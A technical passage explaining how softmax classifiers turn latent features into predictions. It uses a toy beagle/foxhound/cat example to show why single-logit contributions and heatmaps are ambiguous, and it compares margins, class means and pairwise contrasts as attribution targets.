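# Interpreting multi-class neural classifiers through class-correlated latent features

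## How a softmax classifier turns latent features into a decision

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to a breed of dog or a scan to a diagnosis. To do this, the network computes many intermediate quantities, called latent features, which arise from training rather than being specified by hand. Interpretability researchers try to find out which of these features account for the answer and whether people can name them. An obvious starting point is features that vary with the class, such as one that is high for photographs of cats and low for photographs of dogs.

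Many interpretability methods were developed for classifiers with two classes, where a single score determines the answer. Classifiers in practical use often have far more classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000, and a language model picks its next word or word fragment from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Two-class and many-class networks differ in the last few steps of their arithmetic.

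### From the input to one score per class

A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and typically passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The layers up to and including the last hidden one make up the encoder. For a given input, the encoder outputs the latent vector h, the list of activations in the last hidden layer. A latent feature may correspond to one entry of such a list (a neuron), a direction that mixes many entries, or an element of a dictionary learned from the network's activations.

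The final layer turns h into one score per class. Class k has its own weight vector w_k, with one weight for each entry of h, and its own constant b_k, the bias. Its score is the logit:

z_k = w_k·h + b_k

The dot means that the network multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight and adds the products. A single output number for all the classes would not work. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the example of a retailer that sorts product photographs into ten kinds of clothing. If the classes were numbered 1 to 10 and the network predicted the number, an output of 5.5 would place a photograph halfway between a coat and a sandal, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

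A toy classifier with three classes (beagle, foxhound and cat) illustrates the arithmetic. Its encoder outputs three latent features, which correspond to dog shape, small size and cat-like face. Real latent vectors are much longer, and their features are seldom this easy to name. For one photograph, h = (1, 0.5, 0.2). The weight vectors are (3, 1, 0) for beagle, (3, −1, 0) for foxhound and (0, 0, 3) for cat, and there are no biases. The beagle and foxhound vectors differ only in the sign of the small-size weight.

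| Class | From dog shape | From small size | From cat-like face | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.703 |
| Foxhound | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.259 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.039 |

The probabilities in the last column come from the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Exponentiation makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. (The three printed values add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.) Here the exponentials are about 33.1, 12.2 and 1.8, and their sum is 47.1. The exponential function is increasing, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability.

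Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels the common denominator and leaves a simple relation:

log(p_a / p_b) = z_a − z_b

This difference is the margin between classes a and b. When someone asks why the classifier answered a rather than b, a is the target and b is the foil. The beagle's margin over the foxhound is 1, which makes beagle e^1, or about 2.7, times as probable. Its margin over the cat is 2.9, which makes beagle about 18 times as probable. Dive into Deep Learning uses "margin" more narrowly, for the true class's logit minus the highest competing logit. Here, the competitor is whichever foil the person asks about.

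Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and the final layer together to reduce a measure of error over many labelled examples. For softmax classifiers, the usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_t, where t is the correct class. It approaches 0 as p_t approaches 1 and grows without limit as p_t approaches 0. In the example, the loss is about 0.35 if the photograph shows a beagle, 1.35 if it shows a foxhound, and 3.25 if it shows a cat.

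Each training label names a single class, yet trained networks spread probability over several. In *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network trained on classification?*, Xie (2024) passed a photograph of a dog through ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The top class was golden retriever, but Brittany spaniel, Pekinese and papillon also scored high. One reason for this spread is that the expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability p_k of each class k equals its true probability given the input. For a blurry photograph that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, the best possible output is (0.6, 0.4), and a confident guess at "shirt" does worse on average. The probabilities of the lower-ranked classes therefore carry information, and an account of the prediction that ignores them is incomplete.

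Trained networks don't always reach this ideal. Xie trained networks on artificial data whose true probabilities can be calculated from a formula. When the data came from two overlapping bell curves of equal width, the output nearly matched the true probabilities after 100 training updates. When one curve was twice as wide as the other, with the same distance between their centres, the output still deviated markedly after 10,000 updates, mainly in a region with very few training points.

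### Two classes: one margin, one direction

With two classes, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_1) gives:

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2)))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input is the margin z_1 − z_2, which equals (w_1 − w_2)·h + (b_1 − b_2), so only the difference between the two weight vectors affects the predictions. Replacing w_1 and b_1 with the differences w_1 − w_2 and b_1 − b_2, then setting w_2 and b_2 to zero, leaves every prediction unchanged. The result is ordinary logistic regression, as noted in the University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression* lecture notes.

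Geometrically, h is a point and w_1 − w_2 is a direction in the same space. Only the part of a change in h that lies along this direction affects the prediction. The decision boundary is the flat surface where the margin is zero. If the toy classifier had only its beagle and foxhound classes, the margin of 1 would give beagle a probability of 0.731, and the decision would depend only on h's position along the difference of their weight vectors, (0, 2, 0).

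A two-class decision is easy to break down by feature, because whatever counts for one class counts equally against the other. Li, Fung and Abusitta (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Interpretable Feedforward Neural Network*, start from a malware detector with this property. For each file, the detector computes a weight w_i for each feature x_i, adds up the products w_i·x_i and passes the sum through a sigmoid. A feature contributes w_i·x_i to "malicious" and −w_i·x_i to the opposite class. To handle more classes, Li and colleagues had to replace the single list of weights with a matrix that has one row per class. Each feature then has a separate contribution to each class, and its contribution to one class no longer determines its contribution to the others.

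### What further classes add

A softmax over K classes has K logits, but adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, so only K − 1 differences between logits can vary independently. The toy classifier has three classes and therefore two independent differences. If the beagle-foxhound margin is 1.0 and the foxhound-cat margin is 1.9, the beagle-cat margin must be their sum, 2.9. An ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 independent differences.

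With K classes, there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has its own surface in latent space where the two logits tie. That gives 3 surfaces for three classes, 45 for ten and 499,500 for a thousand. The surface for classes a and b is perpendicular to the difference between their weight vectors, w_a − w_b. Class a has the highest logit where its margins over all K − 1 other classes are positive, and this region is convex with flat sides. A tie between a and b doesn't affect the decision where a third class outscores both, so K(K − 1)/2 is an upper limit on the number of boundaries between neighbouring classes. These boundaries are flat in latent space but can curve in pixel space because the encoder is nonlinear.

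In the toy classifier, dog shape adds 3 to the beagle logit, more than any other feature. But it also adds 3 to the foxhound logit, so it contributes nothing to the beagle-foxhound margin. That margin comes entirely from small size (2 × 0.5 = 1). By contrast, dog shape contributes the most to the beagle-cat margin of 2.9. It adds 3, while small size adds 0.5 and the cat-like face subtracts 0.6. More generally, according to the University of Edinburgh notes, a large weight for class k need not favour class k when another class has a larger weight on the same feature.

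All of this assumes that each input belongs to exactly one class, which is false for a photograph of a beagle and a cat. For such cases engineers use multi-label classification, which applies a separate sigmoid to each logit, with no shared denominator. The logits 3.5, 2.5 and 0.6 would then give 0.97 for beagle, 0.92 for foxhound and 0.65 for cat. These numbers need not add up to 1, since each is the probability that one particular class is present, whether or not the others are. A multi-label classifier is in effect K two-class classifiers on one encoder, with one decisive direction w_k for each class. Dog shape's contribution of 3 to the beagle logit would count in full, because the beagle probability would not depend on the foxhound logit.

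### Class-correlated features and used features

A class-correlated feature is a latent feature whose value varies statistically with the class. Researchers look for such features by averaging activations over many examples of one class, or by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the class from the network's activations. A feature is used if changing it changes the network's output. To test this, researchers must intervene by setting the feature to zero (ablation) or replacing it with its value from another input (patching), and then run the rest of the network.

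A feature can be class-correlated even if the classifier does not use it. Suppose the toy encoder also registered collars, and more beagles than foxhounds in the photographs wore one. A probe could use the collar feature to tell the breeds apart better than chance. But if the feature's weight were 0 for all three classes, changing it would not affect the output. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), warns that probes do not always identify features the model uses. The supplement to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves this with a network that adds three integers i, j and k. One hidden value equals i + j exactly, so a probe can recover that sum perfectly, but the value's output weight is 0 and the answer comes entirely from a different hidden value.

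The same thing happens in networks that were not built to demonstrate it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count the objects in simple images, with ten classes for the counts 1 to 10. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, keeps a vector of activations for each patch (768 numbers in this model) and reads its answer from one additional vector, the CLS token. In the final layers, probes on patches that contained an object recovered the count with over 90% accuracy. Yet the prediction did not change when Huang and Chang replaced the activations of these patches with those of the same object from an image with a different count. In the middle layers, probes on these patches were much less accurate, but the same replacement changed the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. The experiment covers one model and 20 pairs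 of synthetic images, and a weak probe does not prove that information is absent. Still, ranking the layers by probe accuracy would have misidentified the ones where these activations affect the prediction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model, where a feature's alignment with a probe did not by itself predict how removing the feature would change the answers.

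A classifier can also use a feature that has no correlation with the class. Suppose the small-size feature also rises when an animal stands far from the camera. A network that registers distance can correct for this by counting distance against beagle and in favour of foxhound. Even if both breeds appear at every distance equally often, so that distance alone doesn't help identify the breed, changing the distance feature changes the decision. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, where a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, yet a model still needs age because normal blood pressure rises with it.

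They also work out the two-class case mathematically. Feature x_1 is the class label (+1 or −1) plus noise, and feature x_2 is only noise. The noises have standard deviations s_1 and s_2 and correlation c. The best linear classifier gives x_2 a weight of −c·s_1/s_2 times the weight on x_1. This weight is nonzero whenever the noises correlate, and it can be arbitrarily large. A network's final layer is a linear classifier on h, so the same argument applies to latent features.

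A second example from Haufe and colleagues shows why "used" needs a careful definition. Let x_1 equal the label minus x_2, so that the best classifier adds the two features and recovers the label. If x_2 changes in the world, x_1 changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. If an experimenter changes only x_2 inside the model, the output changes. Because of such cases, Haufe and colleagues doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning. The phrase is clear if it refers to the second kind of change, an intervention on the network's own quantity with the other features in its layer held fixed. By that definition, the classifier uses x_2 even though x_2 contains no information about the class.

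With many classes, one also has to specify which output the alteration changes. In the toy classifier, setting dog shape to zero lowers the beagle logit to 0.5 and the foxhound logit to −0.5, so cat, whose logit is still 0.6, becomes the predicted class. The ratio of the beagle probability to the foxhound probability does not change. The classifier therefore uses dog shape to tell dogs from cats, but not to tell the two breeds apart.

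Accuracy averaged over classes is a poor way to detect a feature that serves only some of the comparisons, and this problem was central to a dispute in 2018. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the class selectivity of units, meaning how strongly they favour one class over the rest, with the damage done by removing them. Selectivity predicted the damage poorly. In networks for CIFAR-10, a ten-class image collection, the correlation was negative (−0.428), so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly lowers average accuracy, but found that it often does serious damage to a few classes, and that selectivity predicts this class-specific damage reasonably well. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which reviews such experiments,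 notes that the damaged class is not always the one the unit favours and that gains in other classes can hide the loss.

More recent work measures effects on the output directly. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50 (a group of units that apply the same filter across the image) raises or lowers the highest logit. A strongly active channel can lower it, which can't be seen from the activation alone. When they removed channels to destroy the network's accuracy on a chosen class, they found the relevant channels more efficiently from patterns in these contributions than from patterns in the activations. This is good evidence that the method finds features the network uses. But they explained the top logit rather than a margin between two logits, so dog shape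 would receive its full credit of 3 for "beagle" even if the question were why the answer was not "foxhound".

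## Why one class score does not explain a softmax prediction

Dog shape contributes 3 to the toy classifier's beagle logit. A second classifier could give the same probabilities for every photograph even if dog shape contributed 0 to its beagle logit, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. A feature's contribution to a single logit therefore depends partly on an amount shared by all the logits, which has no effect on the prediction.

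### Equal predictions from different contributions

Suppose every logit rises by the same constant c. Each exponential becomes exp(z_k + c) = exp(c)·exp(z_k), and the new probability of class k is:

exp(c)·exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(c)·exp(z_j) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) = p_k

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies each term in the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(c), which cancels. Logits of 13.5, 12.5 and 10.6 therefore give the same probabilities as the toy classifier's 3.5, 2.5 and 0.6.

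The constant added to every logit can differ from one input to the next, so a change of weights can also leave the probabilities unchanged. Adding one vector v to the weight vector of every class changes the logit of class k from z_k = w_k·h + b_k to (w_k + v)·h + b_k = z_k + v·h. Since v·h is the same for all classes, the probabilities stay the same for every h. But the contribution of feature i to class k changes from w_ki·h_i to (w_ki + v_i)·h_i, where w_ki is class k's weight on that feature.

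With v = (−3, 0, 0), the toy classifier changes as follows:

| Class | Original weights | From dog shape | Logit | New weights | From dog shape | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 3.5 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Foxhound | (3, −1, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cat | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0.6 | (−3, 0, 3) | −3 | −2.4 |

Both versions give probabilities of 0.703, 0.259 and 0.039. Dog shape looks like evidence for the two dogs with the original weights, but like evidence against the cat with the new ones. If v were (−5, 0, 0), dog shape would contribute −2 to the beagle score and so seem to count against beagle. In all three versions, it contributes 3 more to each dog's score than to the cat's, and the same amount to both dogs' scores.

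In a deep network, the term common to all the logits need not be linear in h. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add the same arbitrary function of the input, g(x), to every logit. The probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the gradient of each logit with respect to the pixels changes by the gradient of g. Many heatmap methods start from these logit gradients.

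Adding the same constant to every logit leaves a softmax prediction unchanged, but it changes the outputs of separate sigmoids. If the toy classifier were a multi-label one, lowering the beagle logit from 3.5 to 0.5 would lower the beagle probability from 0.97 to 0.62. A two-class model with a single logit also has no common term that can shift without changing the prediction. A two-class softmax does have one, but it has only one margin, the difference between its two logits, so that margin is the obvious thing to explain. With more classes there are several margins, and no single one is the obvious choice.

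### Additive models with more than two classes

The same problem arises in generalised additive models, which people choose because they are easy to interpret. Such a model gives each class a score F_k(x) = Σ_i f_ik(x_i), where the shape function f_ik is the contribution of feature i to class k at each value of the feature. A softmax layer on h is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line.

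A two-class additive model has one curve per feature. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts death from pneumonia. Its curve for age is flat until 50, rises slowly until 67 and quickly until 90, and jumps at 67 and 85. A doctor can read this curve directly because the predicted risk rises, falls and jumps wherever the curve does.

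Zhang and colleagues turned these two properties into axioms for models with any number of classes:

- **Monotonicity.** Where f_ik rises, the log-probability of class k must not fall, on average over the data points with that feature value. Where f_ik falls, the average must not rise.
- **Smoothness.** Of all the models that make the same predictions, the chosen one must have the least total variation in its curves, measured by their squared slopes and squared jumps. A visible jump is then not an artefact of a term that all classes share.

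Neither has to hold in a multi-class model. If v = (0, 2, 0), the toy classifier's weights on small size become 3 for beagle, 1 for foxhound and 2 for cat. The foxhound logit now rises with small size, but the foxhound probability falls because the beagle logit rises faster. Adding the same step to all the curves of one feature makes every curve jump but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues drew six models with three classes and one feature that make identical predictions, even though the curves all rise in one model, all fall in another and oscillate in a third.

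Their remedy, Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability (API), adds the same function g_i to every class's curve for feature i, which leaves every prediction unchanged. At each value of the feature, API first subtracts the mean slope over the classes to minimize the sum of squared slopes. If this gives a class a slope of the wrong sign, API adjusts the shift just enough to make that slope zero. Adding up the adjusted slopes gives the new curves.

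For example, take a feature with weights 3, 2 and 0 for beagle, foxhound and cat. Subtracting their mean, 1.67, gives foxhound a slope of +0.33. But if beagle is usually the most probable class, as in the example photograph, the foxhound probability falls when the feature rises. API would subtract 2 instead, which gives slopes of 1, 0 and −2. A suitable shift always exists because the classes whose logits rise most have probabilities that grow by the largest factor, so some cut-off separates the classes that gain from those that lose.

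Zhang and colleagues tried the method on records of all live births in the United States in 2011, with 12 classes: alive, ten leading causes of death, and other causes. In the usual plots, which show each logit relative to "alive", all 11 curves for death fell as birthweight rose towards 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the risk did not differ more by cause. After API, the curves differed: the risk of death by accident was lower for the smallest babies, and the risk from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kilograms. The original plots were correct about each cause relative to survival, but readers could easily mistake them for the probability of each cause. This evidence comes from one case study, without a controlled test with readers. The monotonicity axiom also concerns averages, so for an individual baby a curve can move in the opposite direction to the predicted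 probability.

### Heatmaps that shift without changing the prediction

For image classifiers, the contributions usually belong to regions of the image. A convolutional network applies small filters at every position, and its last convolutional layer outputs a grid of cells (7 × 7 in ResNet-50), each with one activation per channel. ResNet-50 then averages each channel over the grid to obtain h.

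*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) introduced HiResCAM, which produces a heatmap A_k for each class k. In each cell of the activation grid, HiResCAM multiplies every activation by the gradient of the logit z_k with respect to that activation, then adds the products over the channels. If a single linear layer follows the grid, with or without averaging, the cells of A_k add up to z_k minus the bias. Grad-CAM, an older and more widely used method, averages the gradients over the grid before multiplying, so in some architectures it can highlight cells that do not raise the logit.

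Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove that many different sets of these heatmaps give the same probabilities. Adding any single matrix M, with one entry per cell, to the heatmaps of all the classes changes every logit by the sum of M's entries, so the probabilities stay the same.

For example, suppose the toy classifier's grid has only two cells. The left half of the photograph has activations (2, 1, 0) and the right half has (0, 0, 0.4), which average to h = (1, 0.5, 0.2). The shift in the table below adds −3.5 to the left cell and 3.5 to the right cell of every map.

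| Map | Left | Right | Left after shift | Right after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Foxhound | 2.5 | 0 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Cat | 0 | 0.6 | −3.5 | 4.1 |
| Beagle minus foxhound | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beagle minus cat | 3.5 | −0.6 | 3.5 | −0.6 |

The beagle map has moved entirely from the left half to the right. Here even the logits are unchanged, because the two shifts cancel when summed.

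The proof uses only the maps and does not construct a network that produces the shifted maps. For the toy photograph, adding v = (−3.5, 0, 17.5) to every class's weights produces them. For one image in ResNet-50, v has 2,048 entries and M imposes only 49 conditions, so a suitable v exists if the activation vectors of the 49 cells are linearly independent. But the same v also determines the shift for every other image, so changing the final layer can't produce a freely chosen M for every image at once.

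Setpal and Liu remove the freedom by subtracting one heatmap from another. Their pairwise ContrastiveCAM for classes k and k' is:

C_(k,k') = A_k − A_k'

Any M that both maps share cancels. Without biases, the cells of C_(k,k') add up to the margin z_k − z_k', and all the pairwise maps for class k together determine its probability:

p_k = 1 / Σ_k' exp(−(sum of the cells of C_(k,k')))

In the example, the margins over beagle itself, foxhound and cat are 0, 1 and 2.9, and 1 / (1 + e^−1 + e^−2.9) gives the familiar 0.703. The averaged ContrastiveCAM subtracts the mean map of all K classes:

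C_k = A_k − (1/K) Σ_k' A_k'

For beagle, this gives 1.5 on the left and −0.2 on the right. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) had already subtracted the mean of the other logits in *DiffGradCAM*, a method based on Grad-CAM. Setpal and Liu present using HiResCAM instead as an important difference, because in general only HiResCAM's cells add up to the logit. The difference is slight on ResNet-50, their main test network. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical maps, up to a constant factor, in networks that, like ResNet-50, average the grid and then apply one linear layer.

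### Three conventions for removing the freedom

The infant-mortality plots and the two kinds of ContrastiveCAM represent three conventions, which apply equally to features and to image regions. One can subtract the contributions to a fixed reference class, subtract the mean over all classes, or take the difference for each pair. For beagle in the toy classifier, they give:

| Convention | Dog shape | Small size | Cat-like face | Sum |
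|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (beagle logit) | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Reference class: cat | 3 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 2.9 |
| Class mean | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Pair: beagle minus foxhound | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three conventions are unaffected by a common shift. Given the contributions for all classes, they also contain the same information. For instance, subtracting foxhound's row from beagle's gives the pairwise difference under either of the other two conventions.

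Using a reference class requires only K − 1 values per feature and suits problems with a natural baseline, such as "alive". But the reference class's own contributions are zero by definition, and changing the reference changes how important features appear. For example, dog shape contributes nothing to beagle when foxhound is the reference.

The class mean depends on which classes the designers included. If they added another hound with a weight of 3 on dog shape, the mean contribution would rise from 2 to 2.25, and dog shape's contribution to beagle would fall from 1 to 0.75, even though nothing about the choice between beagle and cat would have changed. The mean also gives an implausible class as much weight as a close competitor. The weighted contrast avoids this by using the classes' probabilities.

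Pairwise differences depend only on the two classes being compared, and they add up to the margin, apart from the difference in biases. However, a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 foils for each prediction, and the answer can depend on which one is chosen. For a question such as "why beagle rather than foxhound?", the pairwise difference is still the right quantity, since the other two conventions involve other classes.

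### What training does to the common part

Training determines how large the common part of the weights is in practice. For one example with correct class t, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − 1 if k = t, and p_k otherwise. The gradient with respect to w_k is this number times h. Adding up over the classes gives:

Σ_k ∂L/∂w_k = (Σ_k p_k − 1)·h = 0

If the toy photograph shows a beagle, the three multipliers of h are −0.2972, 0.2585 and 0.0387, which add up to zero. Stochastic gradient descent without weight decay subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient at each step, so the individual weight vectors change but their sum, Σ_k w_k, keeps the value it had before training.

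*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) uses the shift invariance of the softmax to prove this conservation law for training in infinitely small steps. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that the sum also stays fixed with steps of ordinary size, with or without momentum.

Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2) Σ_k |w_k|² to the loss. At a minimum, the total gradient for each w_k is zero:

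∂L/∂w_k + λ·w_k = 0

Adding these equations over the classes removes the first term and leaves λ Σ_k w_k = 0, so the weight vectors add up to zero. The penalty selects the version of the network that already satisfies the class-mean convention. The toy weights add up to (6, 0, 3), so they are not at such a minimum. Subtracting their mean, (2, 0, 1), from each weight vector leaves every prediction unchanged and lowers the sum of squared weights from 29 to 14.

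Training may stop well before the sum reaches zero. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the sum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, which Kunin and colleagues used for one image classifier, about 37% of the initial sum would remain after 100,000 steps without momentum.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, does not preserve the sum of the class vectors. It divides each update by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients, so classes with different gradient histories have different effective learning rates. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used Adam to train small language models in nine combinations of model and dataset. The length of the mean class vector was 63% to 82% of the average length of the class vectors. In such models, a large part of the typical class vector therefore adds the same amount to every logit and has no effect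 on the probabilities. When they used the same divisor for all classes, the figure fell to 1–3%. These models use the same vectors to read in words and to predict them, but the analysis covers only prediction.

### What follows for a single network

A trained network has fixed weights, so it produces the same logits and the same beagle heatmap each time it is given the same input. Setpal and Liu's theorem relates different networks with equal outputs, so it doesn't show that a given network's heatmap is arbitrary.

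The contributions of 3 and 0 are both correct for the logits of their own networks. If dog shape drops to zero, the beagle logit falls by exactly 3 in the original toy classifier and doesn't change in the version with v = (−3, 0, 0). In both networks, however, the beagle probability falls from 0.703 to 0.404. The two have the same encoder and give equal probabilities for every h, so any experiment on h affects their predictions equally. If an account of the prediction gives dog shape 3 in one network and 0 in the other, it must depend on something other than the prediction. This is a reason to avoid single-logit contributions even for someone who will only study one network.

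This argument assumes that the goal is to explain the prediction. Someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its answer may reasonably care about quantities that later cancel in the softmax. The logit contributions are valid for this purpose, but the contributions to all K logits are needed to see which parts cancel. Gradient heatmaps involve a similar choice because they depend on the network's weights. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) notes that two networks with different weights can receive different maps even if their predictions are identical.

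It is also unclear whether the absolute level of the logits means anything. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training does not require a softmax classifier to tie a shift shared by all logits to features of the image. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look so structured when they could be arbitrary. They hypothesized that each logit acts as an estimate, up to a constant, of how likely an image is to occur within a class. In their experiments, training that improved this estimate also made the gradients more structured. If they are right, a feature's contribution to one logit can carry information about how typical the image is of that class, which is different from information about why one class scored higher than another.

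The part common to all the logits matters little for heatmaps of some standard networks. Piland and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps before and after subtracting the mean of the other logits, using four ImageNet classifiers and 5,000 images. With the maps rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference was below 0.001 for every network. Subtracting the highest competing logit instead changed the maps far more, with mean squared differences of 0.03 to 0.09, or roughly 0.17 to 0.31 per pixel in root-mean-square terms.

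The sum of the class weights probably explains this agreement, although Piland and colleagues did not measure it. If the weight vectors add up to zero, subtracting the mean of the other 999 only makes w_k about 0.1% longer, and rescaling the map removes this difference. Even without weight decay, gradient descent preserves the mean of the initial weights, which is only about 3% as long as a typical weight vector if the 1,000 vectors start as independent random draws centred on zero. Agreement on these four networks is therefore weak evidence about networks with few classes or a long mean vector. Piland and colleagues also confirm that a network's class maps can be misleading even when its predictions remain accurate.

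### Whether a zero in the map means no influence

Setpal and Liu also claim that if a cell is zero in all the pairwise ContrastiveCAMs for a class, that region of the image has no influence on the prediction. In their proof, they remove the zero terms from the sum over cells and note that the probability stays the same. This shows that the cell, with its current activations, adds equally to all the logits, but it is not enough to establish the claim about the image region.

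Pairwise differences for a whole cell can miss influences that cancel within it. Suppose a cell has activations (1, 0, 1), so it registers both dog shape and a cat-like face. Before averaging, it adds 3 to each of the three logits, so all its pairwise differences are zero and removing the whole cell would leave the probabilities unchanged. Removing only the cat-like face, however, would lower the cat logit and raise the probability of both dog classes.

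A second gap in the argument is that a cell can depend on pixels outside the area it covers. Draelos and Carin enlarge the grid and lay it over the photograph, on the grounds that typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. But convolutions combine values from neighbouring positions, so the area that can affect a cell grows over the layers. Based on the filter sizes and strides of ResNet-50, each cell of its final grid can depend on a window more than 400 pixels wide, while the usual input is only 224 pixels wide. This window is an upper limit, since distant pixels may have little effect on a cell, but the proof does not show that only the pixels directly underneath affect it.

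A convolutional filter can also move information from one location to another. Suppose a network's filters detect a dog in the left half of a photograph and write the result into the right-hand cell, while the left-hand cell always stays at zero. Every pairwise map is then zero on the left, even though painting over the left half removes the dog and changes the prediction. Setpal and Liu exclude vision transformers from their method because attention mixes information between patches, and convolution raises the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Testing whether a region matters therefore requires changing its pixels and running the whole network again.

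## Attributing a prediction to features

An attribution method scores each feature's contribution to the network's output. It needs a single output number to divide among the features, and *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) calls this number the explanation target. In a two-class model, the margin is the obvious target. With a softmax over K classes, the target could be any of the K logits, the K probabilities or many combinations of them, and a feature that dominates one of these may contribute nothing to another.

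### The candidate quantities

The table below lists six possible targets for the toy photograph. The last three columns show attributions from gradient × input, a simple method that multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the target with respect to that feature.

| Quantity | Formula | Value | Dog shape | Small size | Cat-like face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle logit | z_b | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
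| Margin over foxhound | z_b − z_f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-odds against the rest | log(p_b / (1 − p_b)) | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.93 | −0.08 |
| Log-probability | log p_b | −0.35 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Probability | p_b | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Margin of both dogs over cat | log(exp(z_b) + exp(z_f)) − z_c | 3.21 | 3 | 0.23 | −0.60 |

Unlike the logit, the other five quantities depend only on differences between logits. The margin suits a question about one named foil, and Setpal and Liu use it for their pairwise ContrastiveCAMs. The log-odds compare the target with all the other classes at once:

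log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) = z_t − log Σ_{s≠t} exp(z_s)

The last term is the log-sum-exp of the competing logits, a smooth version of their maximum. The cross-entropy loss used in training depends on the same log-odds. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) expresses it as log(1 + exp(−log-odds)) for the correct class. Researchers who trace predictions to training examples instead of input features, as in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), also use these log-odds as the output quantity for multi-class models.

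Piland and colleagues also considered the log-odds, shifted by a constant that does not affect the gradient, but when there are many classes they recommend subtracting the mean of the competing logits instead of their log-sum-exp. If the competing logits behave like independent draws from a wide distribution, the largest few dominate the log-sum-exp and make it vary a lot, whereas the mean of 999 logits hardly varies. But the mean is stable because it gives the closest competing class only 1/999 of the weight, so using it loses most of the contrast with that class.

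A log-probability can look like an answer to a pairwise question without being one. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, ask "Why P, rather than Q?" and answer by back-propagating the cross-entropy loss that the network would have if Q were the correct class. For a photograph of a spoonbill with flamingo as Q, the resulting map highlights the bird's neck. The loss is −log p_Q, and its gradient is a weighted sum of margins over Q:

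∇(−log p_Q) = Σ_{j≠Q} p_j(∇z_j − ∇z_Q)

Here ∇ is the list of slopes with respect to all the features, or all the pixels. If the network assigns P a probability near 1, the sum is close to the gradient of the margin between P and Q. Otherwise, other classes also contribute to the sum. With foxhound as Q in the toy example, dog shape receives −0.12, small size 0.72 and the cat-like face 0.02. Dog shape has no effect on the choice between the two breeds, so its −0.12 comes entirely from the comparison of cat with foxhound.

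### From the probability to the weighted contrast

The log-odds, the log-probability and the probability have proportional rows in the table. To see why, start with the slopes of the softmax. Raising the target's logit raises its probability, and raising any other logit lowers it:

∂p_t/∂z_t = p_t(1 − p_t)

∂p_t/∂z_s = −p_t·p_s, for s ≠ t

The chain rule combines these with the gradients of the logits:

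∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t)∇z_t − Σ_{s≠t} p_t·p_s∇z_s

Taking out the common factor p_t(1 − p_t) leaves:

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t)(∇z_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s∇z_s), with α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t)

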